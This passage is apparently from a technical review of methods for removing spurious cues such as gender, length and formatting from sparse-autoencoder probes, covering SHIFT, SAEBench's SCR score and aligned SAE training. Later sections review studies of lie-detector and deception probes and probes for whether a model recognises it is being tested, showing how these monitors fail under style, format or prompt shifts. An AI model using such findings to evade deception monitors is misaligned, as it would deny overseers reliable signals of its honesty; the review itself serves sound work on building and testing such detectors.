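*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), the best-known method of this kind. Sam Marks had the SHIFT experiment in mind when he proposed a fairer test of SAEs.

The training set contained only male professors and female nurses from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies, so gender predicted profession perfectly. Matching the two professions on gender would have left no texts, and no regression could have separated gender from profession. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

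The classifier was a dense probe on Pythia-70M, and the SAEs came in only for the repair. Marks and colleagues trained them on the residual stream and on the outputs of the model's other components at every layer, so that they could change features inside the model before later layers used them. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and keep the most influential ones.
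2. Read each of these features and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant ones inside the model.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same training data.

The first step measures how the classifier's loss $m$ on a text $x$ changes when feature $i$ has an activation of zero:

$$\mathrm{IE}_i = m(x \mid f_i=0)-m(x)$$

A positive value means that the feature was helping. Rerunning the model for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimated the change from gradients at ten points between the feature's actual activation and zero. An SAE probe doesn't need this approximation, because deleting feature $i$ changes the probe's log-odds (the weighted total that logistic regression turns into a probability) by exactly $-w_i z_i$.

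The first step produced 67 features. To interpret them, the researchers looked at the passages from the Pile that activated each feature most, and at the tokens whose predicted probability changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 features irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. They used no labelled examples beyond the biased training set.

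The table gives percent accuracy on the balanced test set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender instead of the profession, so 50% means gender no longer mattered.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
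| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The original classifier had mostly learned gender. After SHIFT and retraining, it was almost as good as one trained on balanced data. The concept bottleneck, which gives the classifier only a text's similarity to a list of named concepts, did clearly worse. Marks and colleagues also tried to apply SHIFT to individual neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

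Ablating features chosen by human judgment gave 76.0% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 62.9% for features chosen automatically with access to the balanced labels. The automatic method ablated the 55 features that mattered most for predicting gender, whatever else they did. Some of them may also have helped the classifier recognise a profession, though the study doesn't test this.

Retraining was risky in this setting because gender still predicted the label in the training data, so the classifier could have relearned the cue from the remaining features. The figure in the gender column fell from 54.0% to 52.0% after retraining, which suggests that those features carried little information about gender.

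### Removing gender without an SAE

Gender is unusually easy to remove from a biography, because words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs" carry most of the information about it. Researchers who later reran the experiment tested how much of SHIFT's success depended on such words. They ablated only the 10 features from the SAE directly after the embedding layer, where the representation of each token does not yet depend on its context.

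| Features ablated | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| 10 at the embedding layer | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| 45 in the rest of the model | 84% | 58.5% |

The 10 embedding features produced most of the improvement and did better than the other 45 combined. An SAE that recognised only individual words would therefore have produced most of it too.

The critics then left out the SAE, deleted pronouns, possessives and gendered titles from the biased training texts, and trained a probe on the model's first layer. The probe reached 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. On the fourth layer, which Marks and colleagues had used, the same method gave 86.5%. With another model, they trained on the embeddings alone, again without the gendered words, and got 92.7%.

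The critics fault the dataset rather than SHIFT, because they consider this dataset and similar ones too simple to show whether SHIFT works. They want SHIFT tested on properties that no list of words can capture, such as whether a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) gives higher scores to correct answers or to flattering ones. They also want it compared with simpler methods, such as deleting words.

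The comparison with word deletion is slightly unfair to SHIFT, since someone who deletes gendered words already knows that gender is the problem. SHIFT is meant to let a person discover this from the features. Once they have, though, editing the texts may be the better fix, because it takes less work and doesn't depend on how well the SAE separates gender from profession.

Length would be a harder test for SHIFT, but none of these experiments tried to remove either total length or average sentence length. A text's total length doesn't depend on particular words, so a builder can remove it from the data only by truncating the texts. The share of full stops partly reveals average sentence length, but deleting them may not hide it, because a model can often tell where a sentence ends without them.

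### The spurious correlation removal score

SAEBench, a public collection of tests for comparing SAEs, includes an automated version of SHIFT. It trains a classifier on data in which an unwanted attribute accompanies the label, ablates the features that most strongly encode the attribute, and measures accuracy on balanced data. The *spurious correlation removal* (SCR) score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

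$$\mathrm{SCR}=\frac{A_{\mathrm{abl}}-A_{\mathrm{base}}}{A_{\mathrm{oracle}}-A_{\mathrm{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the accuracy of the biased classifier, $A_{\mathrm{abl}}$ its accuracy after ablation, and $A_{\mathrm{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained without the spurious correlation. A score of 1 means ablation worked as well as balanced training data, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative score means it lowered accuracy.

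The biography results show how the score behaves. The last column shows our variant of the score, which uses worst-group accuracy in the same formula.

| Features ablated | SCR | Same formula, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| All 55, with retraining | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 10 at the embedding layer | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 45 in the rest of the model | 0.71 | 0.51 |

The last two rows have almost the same average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy differs by 0.20. Anyone who uses the score to choose an SAE should therefore compute both versions.

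An SAE scores high only if it represents the unwanted attribute in features that represent little else. If the ablated features also represent the concept, accuracy and the score both fall. However, the unwanted attribute is specified in advance and used to choose which features to ablate. The benchmark therefore measures how cleanly an SAE separates two known attributes, but does not test whether a person reading the features would have noticed the unwanted one.

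### Aligned training

SAE training itself can affect how well deletion works. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, define a feature's *alignment score* as the inner product of its encoder and decoder vectors:

$$a_i=W^{enc}_i\cdot W^{dec}_i$$

In the standard SAEs examined, many features scored near 1, but a substantial number scored near 0. Features with higher scores were more likely to turn up in a second SAE (a correlation of 0.65). They were also somewhat easier to interpret, but the correlation was only 0.32, so the score is a poor predictor of how interpretable any one feature is.

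The alignment score has a direct consequence for ablation. Suppose a feature has an activation of $f_i$ and a builder removes its contribution, $f_i W^{dec}_i$, from the model's activations. Running the encoder again on the result gives

$$f_i - f_i\,a_i = (1-a_i)\,f_i$$

With a score of 1, the feature is inactive. With a score of 0.2, it keeps 80% of its activation, so most of what made it active remains. This is our own calculation, and it applies to changing the model's activations, as SHIFT does. It doesn't apply to an SAE probe that drops a column, because that probe never uses the decoder.

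Brzozowski and Chung force every score to equal 1. They train a free vector $A_i$ for each feature and compute the encoder vector from it:

$$W^{enc}_i=A_i+\frac{1-A_i\cdot W^{dec}_i}{\|W^{dec}_i\|^2}\,W^{dec}_i$$

Taking the inner product of both sides with $W^{dec}_i$ gives exactly 1, whatever $A_i$ is. The change adds no settings to tune. It also nearly eliminated features that never become active, which made up about 20% of features in the standard 4,000-feature SAEs.

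On the SCR test, with dictionaries of about 65,000 features, the aligned SAEs for Pythia-160M beat the standard ones at every sparsity level. For Gemma 2 2B, the standard SAEs were slightly better up to about 110 active features per token. Above that, the aligned ones were better, and their lead grew with the number of active features. Brzozowski and Chung conclude that alignment helps more as the SAE has to be more selective, but their Gemma results suggest the opposite, since an SAE with more active features is less selective.

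This is still useful for building a probe, because SAE probes for Gemma 2 2B worked best with around 200 active features, and alignment helped at that number. The evidence covers only two fairly small models, and the unwanted attributes are simple ones like gender.

### Why deletion can fail

A deleted feature may have been only one of several that carried the cue. In the earlier example, 16 irrelevant features, each active on 1% of tokens, together revealed whether a text had 20 or 60 tokens. Deleting some of them helps less than one might hope:

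| Features left | AUC for recognising the longer text |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.64 |

A person reading these features would also have no reason to delete them. One might be accurately labelled as cooking and another as brackets, since they reveal length only through the pooling. Choosing which features to delete by their meaning therefore can't fix a fault in the pooling. That method is suited to faults in the dataset, where an accurate label can show that a feature has nothing to do with the task.

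*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* provides some direct evidence of this redundancy. For individual features in their detectors, the researchers either ablated the feature or gave a Gemini model the feature's description and asked it to rewrite the text to remove only the described property. If no other feature carried the same cue, the two interventions should change the detector's log-odds by about the same amount. Positive values in the table mean that the feature or property had pushed the detector towards "AI".

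| Feature's description | Change from ablation | Change from rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Forms of "to be" | −0.028 | −0.538 |
| Full stops, commas, colons | −0.045 | −0.733 |
| Capitalised words at the start of sentences, or names | +0.229 | +1.60 |
| Commas within sentences | −0.164 | −0.181 |

The last feature seems to account for almost the whole effect of its cue. For the first two features, rewriting had 16 to 19 times the effect of ablation, so other features presumably encoded the same properties. However, rewriting also changed the remaining features by 17% to 36% of their typical activation in these four cases, and some of those changes may have been unrelated to the cue.

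Across all features, the effects of ablation and rewriting had a rank correlation of 0.36 to 0.62 on general text and 0.69 to 0.81 on academic peer reviews. A builder can therefore use ablation to identify roughly which features matter, but a small ablation effect doesn't show that the classifier ignores the property.

Dropping columns from an SAE probe will probably work less well than SHIFT did, and redundancy may also explain why. Ablating a gender feature early in the model keeps later layers from building on it. Dropping a column from a probe's inputs happens after the model has run, so any other feature that encodes the cue is still among the inputs.

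Deletion can also fail when the feature tracks both the concept and the nuisance property. In the previous section's example, deleting the feature would remove the 20 points due to the concept, which residualising within classes keeps. Deletion is the better choice only when the feature has little to do with the concept, or when nobody can measure the nuisance property.

### Penalising similar directions

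In *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) try to deal with the leftover cues by deleting the unwanted features and also penalising the classifier for using similar directions. Their classifier is a dense probe, and they use the SAE only to identify directions the probe should avoid.

The researchers trained a TopK SAE with 65,536 features on the middle layer of Mistral-7B-Instruct, then continued training it on the texts for each task. GPT-4o-mini summarised the ten passages that most activated each feature and rated the feature's relevance to the task as "yes", "probably", "maybe" or "no". A feature counted as unintended if it had a clear meaning and any rating other than "yes". In the task of detecting harmful requests, a feature for planning robberies was relevant, but features for the word "According" and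 for household repairs with glue were not.

If $U$ is the set of unintended features and $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, the method first subtracts the unintended features that are active:

$$x_+=x-\sum_{i\in U}\max(0,\;x\cdot w_i)\,w_i$$

It then trains a logistic regression with weights $\theta$ on $x_+$, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}(y,f(x_+))+\beta\sum_{i\in U}|\theta\cdot w_i|$$

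The first term is the usual logistic regression loss. In the second, $\theta\cdot w_i$ is how much the log-odds change when the activations move one unit in the direction of feature $i$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

For example, suppose an unwanted length feature has the direction $(1,0)$ and a relevant feature has the direction $(0.6,0.8)$. If a classifier has weights $(0.6,0.8)$, its log-odds rise by 1 for every unit of the relevant feature, but also by 0.6 for every unit of length. The penalty pushes the weights towards $(0,0.8)$, where length has no effect and each unit of the relevant feature still raises the log-odds by 0.64.

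Wu and colleagues tested the method on three tasks:

- **Toxic requests.** They trained on conversations from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of helpful and harmful chats, and tested on 2,853 real user queries, 7.33% of them toxic.
- **Preferred answers.** The classifier had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. They trained on the helpful part of HH-RLHF and tested on 2,985 pairs from another dataset.
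- **Diagnosis.** The classifier had to distinguish pneumonia from upper respiratory infections in conversations between patients and doctors. The whole dataset had 529 conversations.

The table gives F1 scores in percent, with standard deviations over six random seeds. F1 is high only if the classifier finds most of the positives without flagging many negatives. Training of the ordinary probe stopped when its validation accuracy stopped improving. The next column gives the score of whichever standard method of preventing overfitting did best on each task.

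| Task | Ordinary probe | Best standard method | Deletion only | Deletion and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic requests | 40.99 ± 2.38 | 44.79 ± 1.83 | 40.78 ± 2.50 | 50.38 ± 0.63 |
| Preferred answers | 69.01 ± 0.97 | 71.47 ± 0.54 | 67.54 ± 1.26 | 72.44 ± 0.14 |
| Diagnosis | 63.16 ± 3.66 | 65.15 ± 3.61 | 64.14 ± 4.15 | 68.18 ± 6.11 |

Deletion alone brought no clear gain on any task. Wu and colleagues attribute this to cues that remained in the other features. Adding the penalty raised the F1 score for toxic requests by almost 10 points, which is the most convincing result because the test queries came from a different source than the training data. The gain on preferred answers was about one point over the best standard method. Results on the diagnosis task varied too much between seeds to support a firm conclusion.

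The score that Wu and colleagues reported for preferred answers is also the highest they plotted for any value of $\beta$. This probably doesn't matter much, because the score stayed at 70% or above over a wide range of values, compared with 69% for the ordinary probe.

The gains could instead come from general regularisation. Mistral-7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a few thousand unintended features could cover nearly every direction. The penalty would then shrink all the weights, relevant or not. Penalising the same number of randomly chosen features would show how much of the benefit comes from knowing what the features mean.

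The method also doesn't fully address the problem that motivated it. Wu and colleagues give the example of a job-recommendation system that deletes gender but can still infer it from the name "Alice", because name and gender are correlated in the data. The penalty, however, depends only on whether the two features point in similar directions. If the name feature is at right angles to the gender feature, the classifier can use the name without penalty.

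They had considered penalising the covariance between the unintended features and the predictions, which would catch such a case, but rejected the idea because a sparse feature is active so rarely that estimating its average can take tens of thousands of texts. Length is easier to estimate because every text has a length. A builder who suspects that a classifier relies on length can measure how length relates to the predictions directly and use the repairs from the previous section. The direction penalty is more useful for rare cues that only a feature's name reveals.

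### Keeping only features with reliable descriptions

Judging a feature's relevance is pointless if its description is wrong. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (University of Pennsylvania and Google DeepMind, October 2026) therefore filters features by how well their descriptions predict their activations.

The detector uses SAEs at four layers of Gemma 2 2B, each with 16,384 features, and takes each feature's maximum activation across a text. To describe a feature, the researchers sort documents into bins by its maximum activation, with a separate bin for documents where it is inactive. A Gemini model receives ten documents from across the bins and writes a description of at most 20 words. The same model then predicts, from the description alone, which bin each of 50 documents came from. The feature's score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true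 bins.

The researchers kept features with a score of at least 0.7 and trained an L1-regularised logistic regression on them. They tried three kinds of SAE: the public Gemma Scope SAEs, the same SAEs after further training on texts from the detection task, and SAEs trained on a version of Gemma that was itself an AI-text detector. The table shows the AUC before and after filtering. The last three columns show results on held-out collections whose texts differ from the training data.

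| SAE | Same sources | COLING development test | COLING test | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.971 → 0.952 | 0.962 → 0.938 | 0.942 → 0.882 | 0.952 → 0.930 |
| Further trained | 0.978 → 0.969 | 0.967 → 0.968 | 0.959 → 0.953 | 0.953 → 0.945 |
| For the detector model | 0.995 → 0.992 | 0.910 → 0.911 | 0.831 → 0.824 | 0.917 → 0.920 |

Filtering barely reduced detection performance with the further-trained SAEs, but with the public SAEs it lowered the AUC on the COLING test set by 0.060. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human texts, the share of AI texts the detector caught fell from 81.8% to 61.3%. This may be partly because only about half of the public SAEs' features passed the filter, compared with two thirds of the further-trained SAEs' features. Anyone who wants to filter features should therefore plan to train the SAE further on texts from the task.

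Many of the features the filter removed must have been useful for recognising AI text, even though nobody could describe them well. For the public SAEs, removing them lowered the score by 0.019 on the familiar sources and by 0.022 to 0.060 on the others. If the removed features had mostly been shortcuts, the loss should have been smaller on new data than on familiar data.

An earlier paper, *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2026), proposed removing a fixed number of the least interpretable features from the classifier. As *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* points out, this doesn't guarantee that the rest are interpretable. If 8,000 of 16,384 features have poor descriptions and the builder removes the worst 1,000, the classifier can still use the other 7,000. A fixed interpretability threshold avoids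 this problem, but the builder can't know in advance how many features will remain.

Neither approach specifically removes distractors, because a feature can have an accurate description and still track a nuisance property. Suppose a feature activates at the tenth word of a sentence and strengthens until the sentence ends. Its description might be "words late in a long sentence". The Gemini model receives about 20 tokens on either side of the most active one, which is often enough to show how long the sentence has been running. If the model ranks the documents in roughly the right order, the feature scores above 0.7 and stays in the classifier. The score doesn't depend on the label or the task.

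Some of the published features closely resemble this example. One from the public SAEs, described as "period punctuation mark at the end of sentences", passed the filter. On average, it multiplied the odds of "AI" by 0.72 in the texts where the researchers ablated it. With max pooling, its value can also rise with the number of sentences. A feature for position in the whole document might fail the filter, but only because a short excerpt doesn't show where in the document it came from.

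The filter may even favour simple surface cues, since these are the easiest to describe. On a collection of academic peer reviews, every detector that the researchers trained was nearly perfect, which made them suspect shortcuts. Several of the most predictive features were about formatting, and all of them had passed a stricter threshold of 0.85:

| Feature's description | Score | Human reviews | AI reviews |
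|---|---|---|---|
| Double colons after bold section headings | 0.860 | 11 | 54,293 |
| Opening square brackets in lists | 0.866 | 7 | 22,541 |
| Closing parenthesis followed by a full stop | 0.853 | 45,779 | 30 |

A description can also score highly and still be inaccurate. The researchers give the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If the documents never contain "Tom" in any other context, the description "the word Tom" will get a perfect score. In an informal check, they asked language models to turn some of the descriptions into search patterns. About half matched their feature almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The texts used to check a description therefore need to include cases where the word appears without the supposed context. An ordinary sample of the classifier's training data may not contain such cases.

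The filter is most useful before the human judgment step in SHIFT. It leaves a shorter list of features whose descriptions a reader can mostly trust, though the reader still has to decide which ones belong in the classifier. For AI-text detection, the researchers think even formatting can be legitimate evidence if AI systems produce it consistently in different contexts, and they leave that decision to whoever audits the detector. Sentence length could qualify too if a model wrote longer sentences than people on any subject, but not if the human texts were chat messages and the AI texts were essays.

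## Testing the cleaned classifier where the cue no longer helps

As with the bioweapons classifier, testing on held-out texts from the same collection can't show whether removing a length cue worked, because the cue still predicts the label in those texts.

Suppose a classifier trained on the earlier 80/20 dataset correctly labels 95% of the long positives and short negatives, which fit the usual pattern, but only 60% of the short positives and long negatives. Suppose also that after a repair, it correctly labels 85% of the texts in each of the four groups.

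| Test data | Long positives / long negatives | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 80% / 20% | 88% | 85% |
| Balanced | 50% / 50% | 77.5% | 85% |
| Reversed | 20% / 80% | 67% | 85% |

Someone who looked only at the first row would reject a repair that worked as intended. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports the same conflict in real data. In some cases, models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on shifted data, so familiar data is a poor basis for choosing between models.

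### Deciding whether length should count

The tests below treat any use of length as a fault, so the classifier's builder first has to decide whether it is one. The builder can start by asking whether the correct label would change if someone made a text longer without adding anything relevant. The label "rambling" would change, so length is part of that concept. A request for help with burglary is still one if someone adds a remark about the weather, so length is a distractor for a classifier that detects such requests.

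Whether a classifier should use length can depend on what it is for. Suppose a label records whether an answer contains at least one false statement, and each sentence has a 2% chance of being false. Then about 10% of five-sentence answers are positives, compared with 45% of thirty-sentence answers, even though adding a true sentence to an answer never changes its label. A classifier should therefore use length if it estimates the risk of an error somewhere in the answer, but not if it is meant to recognise the errors themselves. Labelling individual sentences would avoid most of the problem.

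When length is legitimate evidence, it is better to give the classifier the token count as a separate input than to let it pick up length through features with unrelated names. A reader can then see how much weight length has. But even a real link between length and the label may not last if people have a reason to evade the classifier, because anyone can pad a request.

Before running the tests, the builder should write down which cues count as legitimate and which results would count as a pass. Otherwise, the builder may be tempted to call a cue legitimate after finding that the classifier depends on it.

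### Balanced and reversed groups

Balanced and reversed test sets don't necessarily require separate collections. If $A_g$ is the accuracy in group $g$ and $m_g$ is that group's share of the texts, the overall accuracy is

$$A=\sum_g m_g A_g$$

The builder can measure accuracy once in each of the four groups, then calculate it for any mix of them, as long as the texts within each group stay similar. Worst-group accuracy is the smallest $A_g$. With 100 texts in a group and an accuracy of 85%, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so results from small groups can miss a real failure or show a false one. The decision threshold should stay fixed after training, since adjusting it on the test texts could hide a difference between groups.

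The next table gives the most likely explanation for each combination of changes after a repair.

| Same source | Reversed data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | The classifier relied on the cue and now relies on it less |
| Falls | Falls by a similar amount | The repair removed part of the concept |
| Unchanged | Rises | The retrained classifier found better evidence |
| Unchanged | Unchanged and much lower than on the same source | Other features still carry the cue |
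| Unchanged | Unchanged and about as high as on the same source | The classifier hardly used the cue in the first place |
| Falls | Rises well above the same-source result | The repair overcorrected, and the classifier now uses the cue in reverse |
| Rises | Falls | The repair leaked the cue into the features |

Cleaning often removes the concept by accident. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) measures worst-group accuracy on test data without the spurious correlation, and attributes the accuracy losses of three erasure methods, including LEACE, to the removal of features that the main task needed. A regression on length alone can also overcorrect, as in the earlier worked example.

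Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, gives an example with dense probes. Earlier studies trained probes to detect whether a model is processing a test question or a real user's request. But test questions usually have a fixed format, such as multiple choice, while users write freely. Devbunova therefore built all four combinations of purpose and format, using a language model to rewrite user requests as benchmark questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Devbunova trained one probe on only the two usual combinations and another on all four. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

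| Prompts | Usual combinations only | All four combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in benchmark format | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Test questions in conversational form | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests in benchmark format | 5.5 | 92.8 |
| User requests in conversational form | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The first probe was almost perfect on the two combinations it had trained on, but it averaged 51% over all four, and its worst-group accuracy was zero. It had learned the format, and length was not the cause, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the two usual groups. Before matching, the median test question had 248 characters and the median user request had 113.

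The second probe's success is harder to interpret. Its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so it could have learned to recognise the sources. The conversational "test questions" were only opening lines from a collection of dialogues, and it isn't obvious that a model should treat those as tests. Testing the probe on prompts from a fifth source would be a better check.

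Edited test prompts can introduce cues of their own. At first, some rewritten requests contained answers that the rewriting model had filled in, and the first probe misclassified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites. After Devbunova removed these answers, which had hidden part of the fault, the probe misclassified 94–95%.

### Lie detectors when truth and the cue disagree

Reversed data are most informative when the builder can name several possible cues and reverse each one separately. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, did this for eight existing probes and a ninth of their own, all of them dense. They built three datasets in which truth runs against another property:

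- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains examples in which a scoring rule rewards false answers, so the model is more likely to give a false answer next.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.
- **Compliance.** The false answer follows a formatting instruction, such as to use square brackets, and the true answer breaks it.

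They also collected answers from models playing characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther. In the ordinary version, true answers came with a standard assistant prompt and false ones with a character prompt, so a probe could separate them using the prompt alone. In the *shared-prompt* version, true and false answers both came with the character prompt. The table shows AUCs for six of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

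| Probe's training data | Characters, ordinary | Characters, shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
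| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus instructions to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

An AUC of 0.032 means that the probe scores the false but compliant answer as more truthful in about 97% of comparisons, so it is almost certainly tracking compliance or something closely tied to it. An AUC near 0.5 is more ambiguous, because the probe may track neither truth nor compliance, or both about equally.

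The new probe's perfect scores are partly due to its training data, which already contained cases where truth conflicted with compliance and likelihood. Its score of 0.976 on the shared-prompt test is better evidence, since the probe had not trained on any of the characters.

A probe that passes all three tests may still rely on a fourth cue. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe had near-perfect AUCs on the likelihood, persona belief and compliance tests, but only 0.171 on the shared-prompt test. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that further cues probably remain. Anyone building an SAE probe should likewise reverse text length, sentence length and formatting one at a time, and then test on data that resemble actual use.

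### Equal lengths by padding

The most direct test for length uses the exact-length pairs described earlier. If the two classes don't overlap in length, the builder can pad the shorter texts, but the padding must vary as much as the text it stands in for.

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, shows why. The study looks for signs of lying in *residual rank*, a single number computed from the activations of all tokens in a text. If $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ are the singular values of the matrix of activations, from largest to smallest, then

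$$\mathrm{RR}=1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

The value is high when the tokens' activations vary in many directions. It tends to rise with prompt length, and the prompts that produced lies were longer than those that produced honest answers. Nyoma therefore added repeated "Note:" tokens to the honest prompts until the lengths matched.

In a test of one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 20 geography facts, residual rank was still higher for the lie in all 20 pairs after padding, and the AUC stayed at 1.0. Padding raised the average for honest answers from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for lies, so it closed about a quarter of the gap.

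This is weaker evidence against a length effect than it seems. Repeating one token adds many similar activation vectors, which should raise residual rank less than ordinary sentences would. The lies also came from role-play instructions and the honest answers from direct questions, so wording and structure still differed. Padding with equally long instructions for honest role-play would control for both problems. The sample is also small. If the true success rate were 86%, all 20 pairs would still be correct about 5% of the time.

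### New styles and new domains

A cue that nobody has thought to reverse may still fail when the style or subject changes. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained dense probes on answers from Gemma 3 models instructed to be honest or to lie, then tested them on answers in eight styles, including pirate talk, formal academic prose and sarcasm, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive examples of each.

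| Model size | AUC, original style | Average AUC, eight styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 1.000 | 0.652 |
| 4 billion | 1.000 | 0.759 |
| 12 billion | 1.000 | 0.609 |
| 27 billion | 0.993 | 0.485 |

Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The average AUC was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter one. Kumar concludes that the larger model's probe collapsed entirely because its training data was narrow.

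Most of the improvement seems to have come from changing the layer. The second experiment used a different layer of the 27-billion-parameter model, where a probe trained without the extra styles had an average AUC of 0.921 on the same four styles, up from 0.485 at the old layer. Adding varied training data raised the average by only another 0.062. When a classifier fails on a new style, it is therefore worth trying other layers as well as more varied training texts.

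The probes may detect the instruction to lie rather than deception itself. In 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model was instructed to lie but gave the correct answer, and the probes recognised these examples just as well as actual lies. Testing on style-shifted data cannot reveal this problem, because the instruction accompanies the label in every style.

Subject matter can have an even larger effect. In a 27-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on simple factual lies had an AUC of 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on a benchmark where the model's answers contradict its apparent beliefs.

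The most relevant evidence for SAE features comes from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), in which Heindrich, Torr and colleagues looked for features that indicate whether a model can answer a question. They selected single features from SAEs with about 131,000 features each, using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. The best features were about 80% accurate on SQuAD, compared with about 90% for a dense probe.

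On new datasets, the top features' accuracy ranged from near chance to better than the dense probe's. At layer 31, some of the top features matched the dense probe on similar questions about news passages, and some did well on questions about celebrities, where the dense probe did badly. The features did badly on yes/no questions. At layer 20, only one of the top features did better than guessing on the celebrity questions. The dense probe's accuracy on new datasets also varied considerably with the sample of training examples.

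The researchers did find better features when they selected on each dataset separately. Every dataset had a feature with over 80% accuracy, but it was often not one that selection on SQuAD had found. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did no better than the best single feature. Most of these results use each feature's value before the activation function sets low values to zero, so they apply only approximately to SAE probes, which usually use the values after this step. With those values, fewer features were useful, but the overall pattern was the same.

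Distractors do not explain all these failures. A SQuAD question is answerable if the passage contains the answer, whereas a celebrity question is answerable if the model has learned about the person. A feature could track the first property perfectly without responding to the second. Rewording the SQuAD prompt in five ways hardly affected either kind of probe, so that milder test would not have revealed the problem.

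The new domain needs positives as well as negatives. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a study of image SAEs, points out that a feature can have few false alarms on unfamiliar inputs without detecting the concept reliably. It may just be inactive on them. The choice of domain matters too. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another, and recommend using the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand. For the burglary detector, that means testing on real requests from the service that will use it.

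### Trying to predict length again

The builder can also repeat the earlier check on the cleaned features, using all the selected ones to predict length. This requires a newly trained predictor, since an old one may fail only because the repair removed the direction it used. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes this argument about deleting a single probe direction. *LEACE* cites similar failures of adversarial training, which penalises a network while a second model can still predict the unwanted property. Newly trained predictors often recovered information that the training seemed to have removed.

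A linear predictor is not enough to test whether the features still carry information about length. With mean pooling, the 16 irrelevant features from the earlier example have the same expected values in short and long texts, so a linear regression can't use them to predict length. A nonlinear model can still recover the length by counting the nonzero values.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) also warns that linear erasure in general protects only against linear predictors. The right standard for removing a cue therefore depends on what kind of predictor will use the cleaned activations.

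| Linear predictor | Nonlinear predictor | What the builder can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | The removal may have worked, provided the same predictors succeed on the uncleaned features |
| Fails | Succeeds | Logistic regression is probably safe, but a decision tree, a neural network or later binarising could recover length |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Length is still available, and only the group tests can show whether the classifier uses it |

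Erasing the cue until both predictors fail is not always worthwhile. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) studies the trade-off between hiding a property from nonlinear predictors and keeping the features useful. If the final classifier is a logistic regression and does equally well in all four groups, stronger erasure may only remove more of the concept.

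### Features that a probe reads but the model hardly uses

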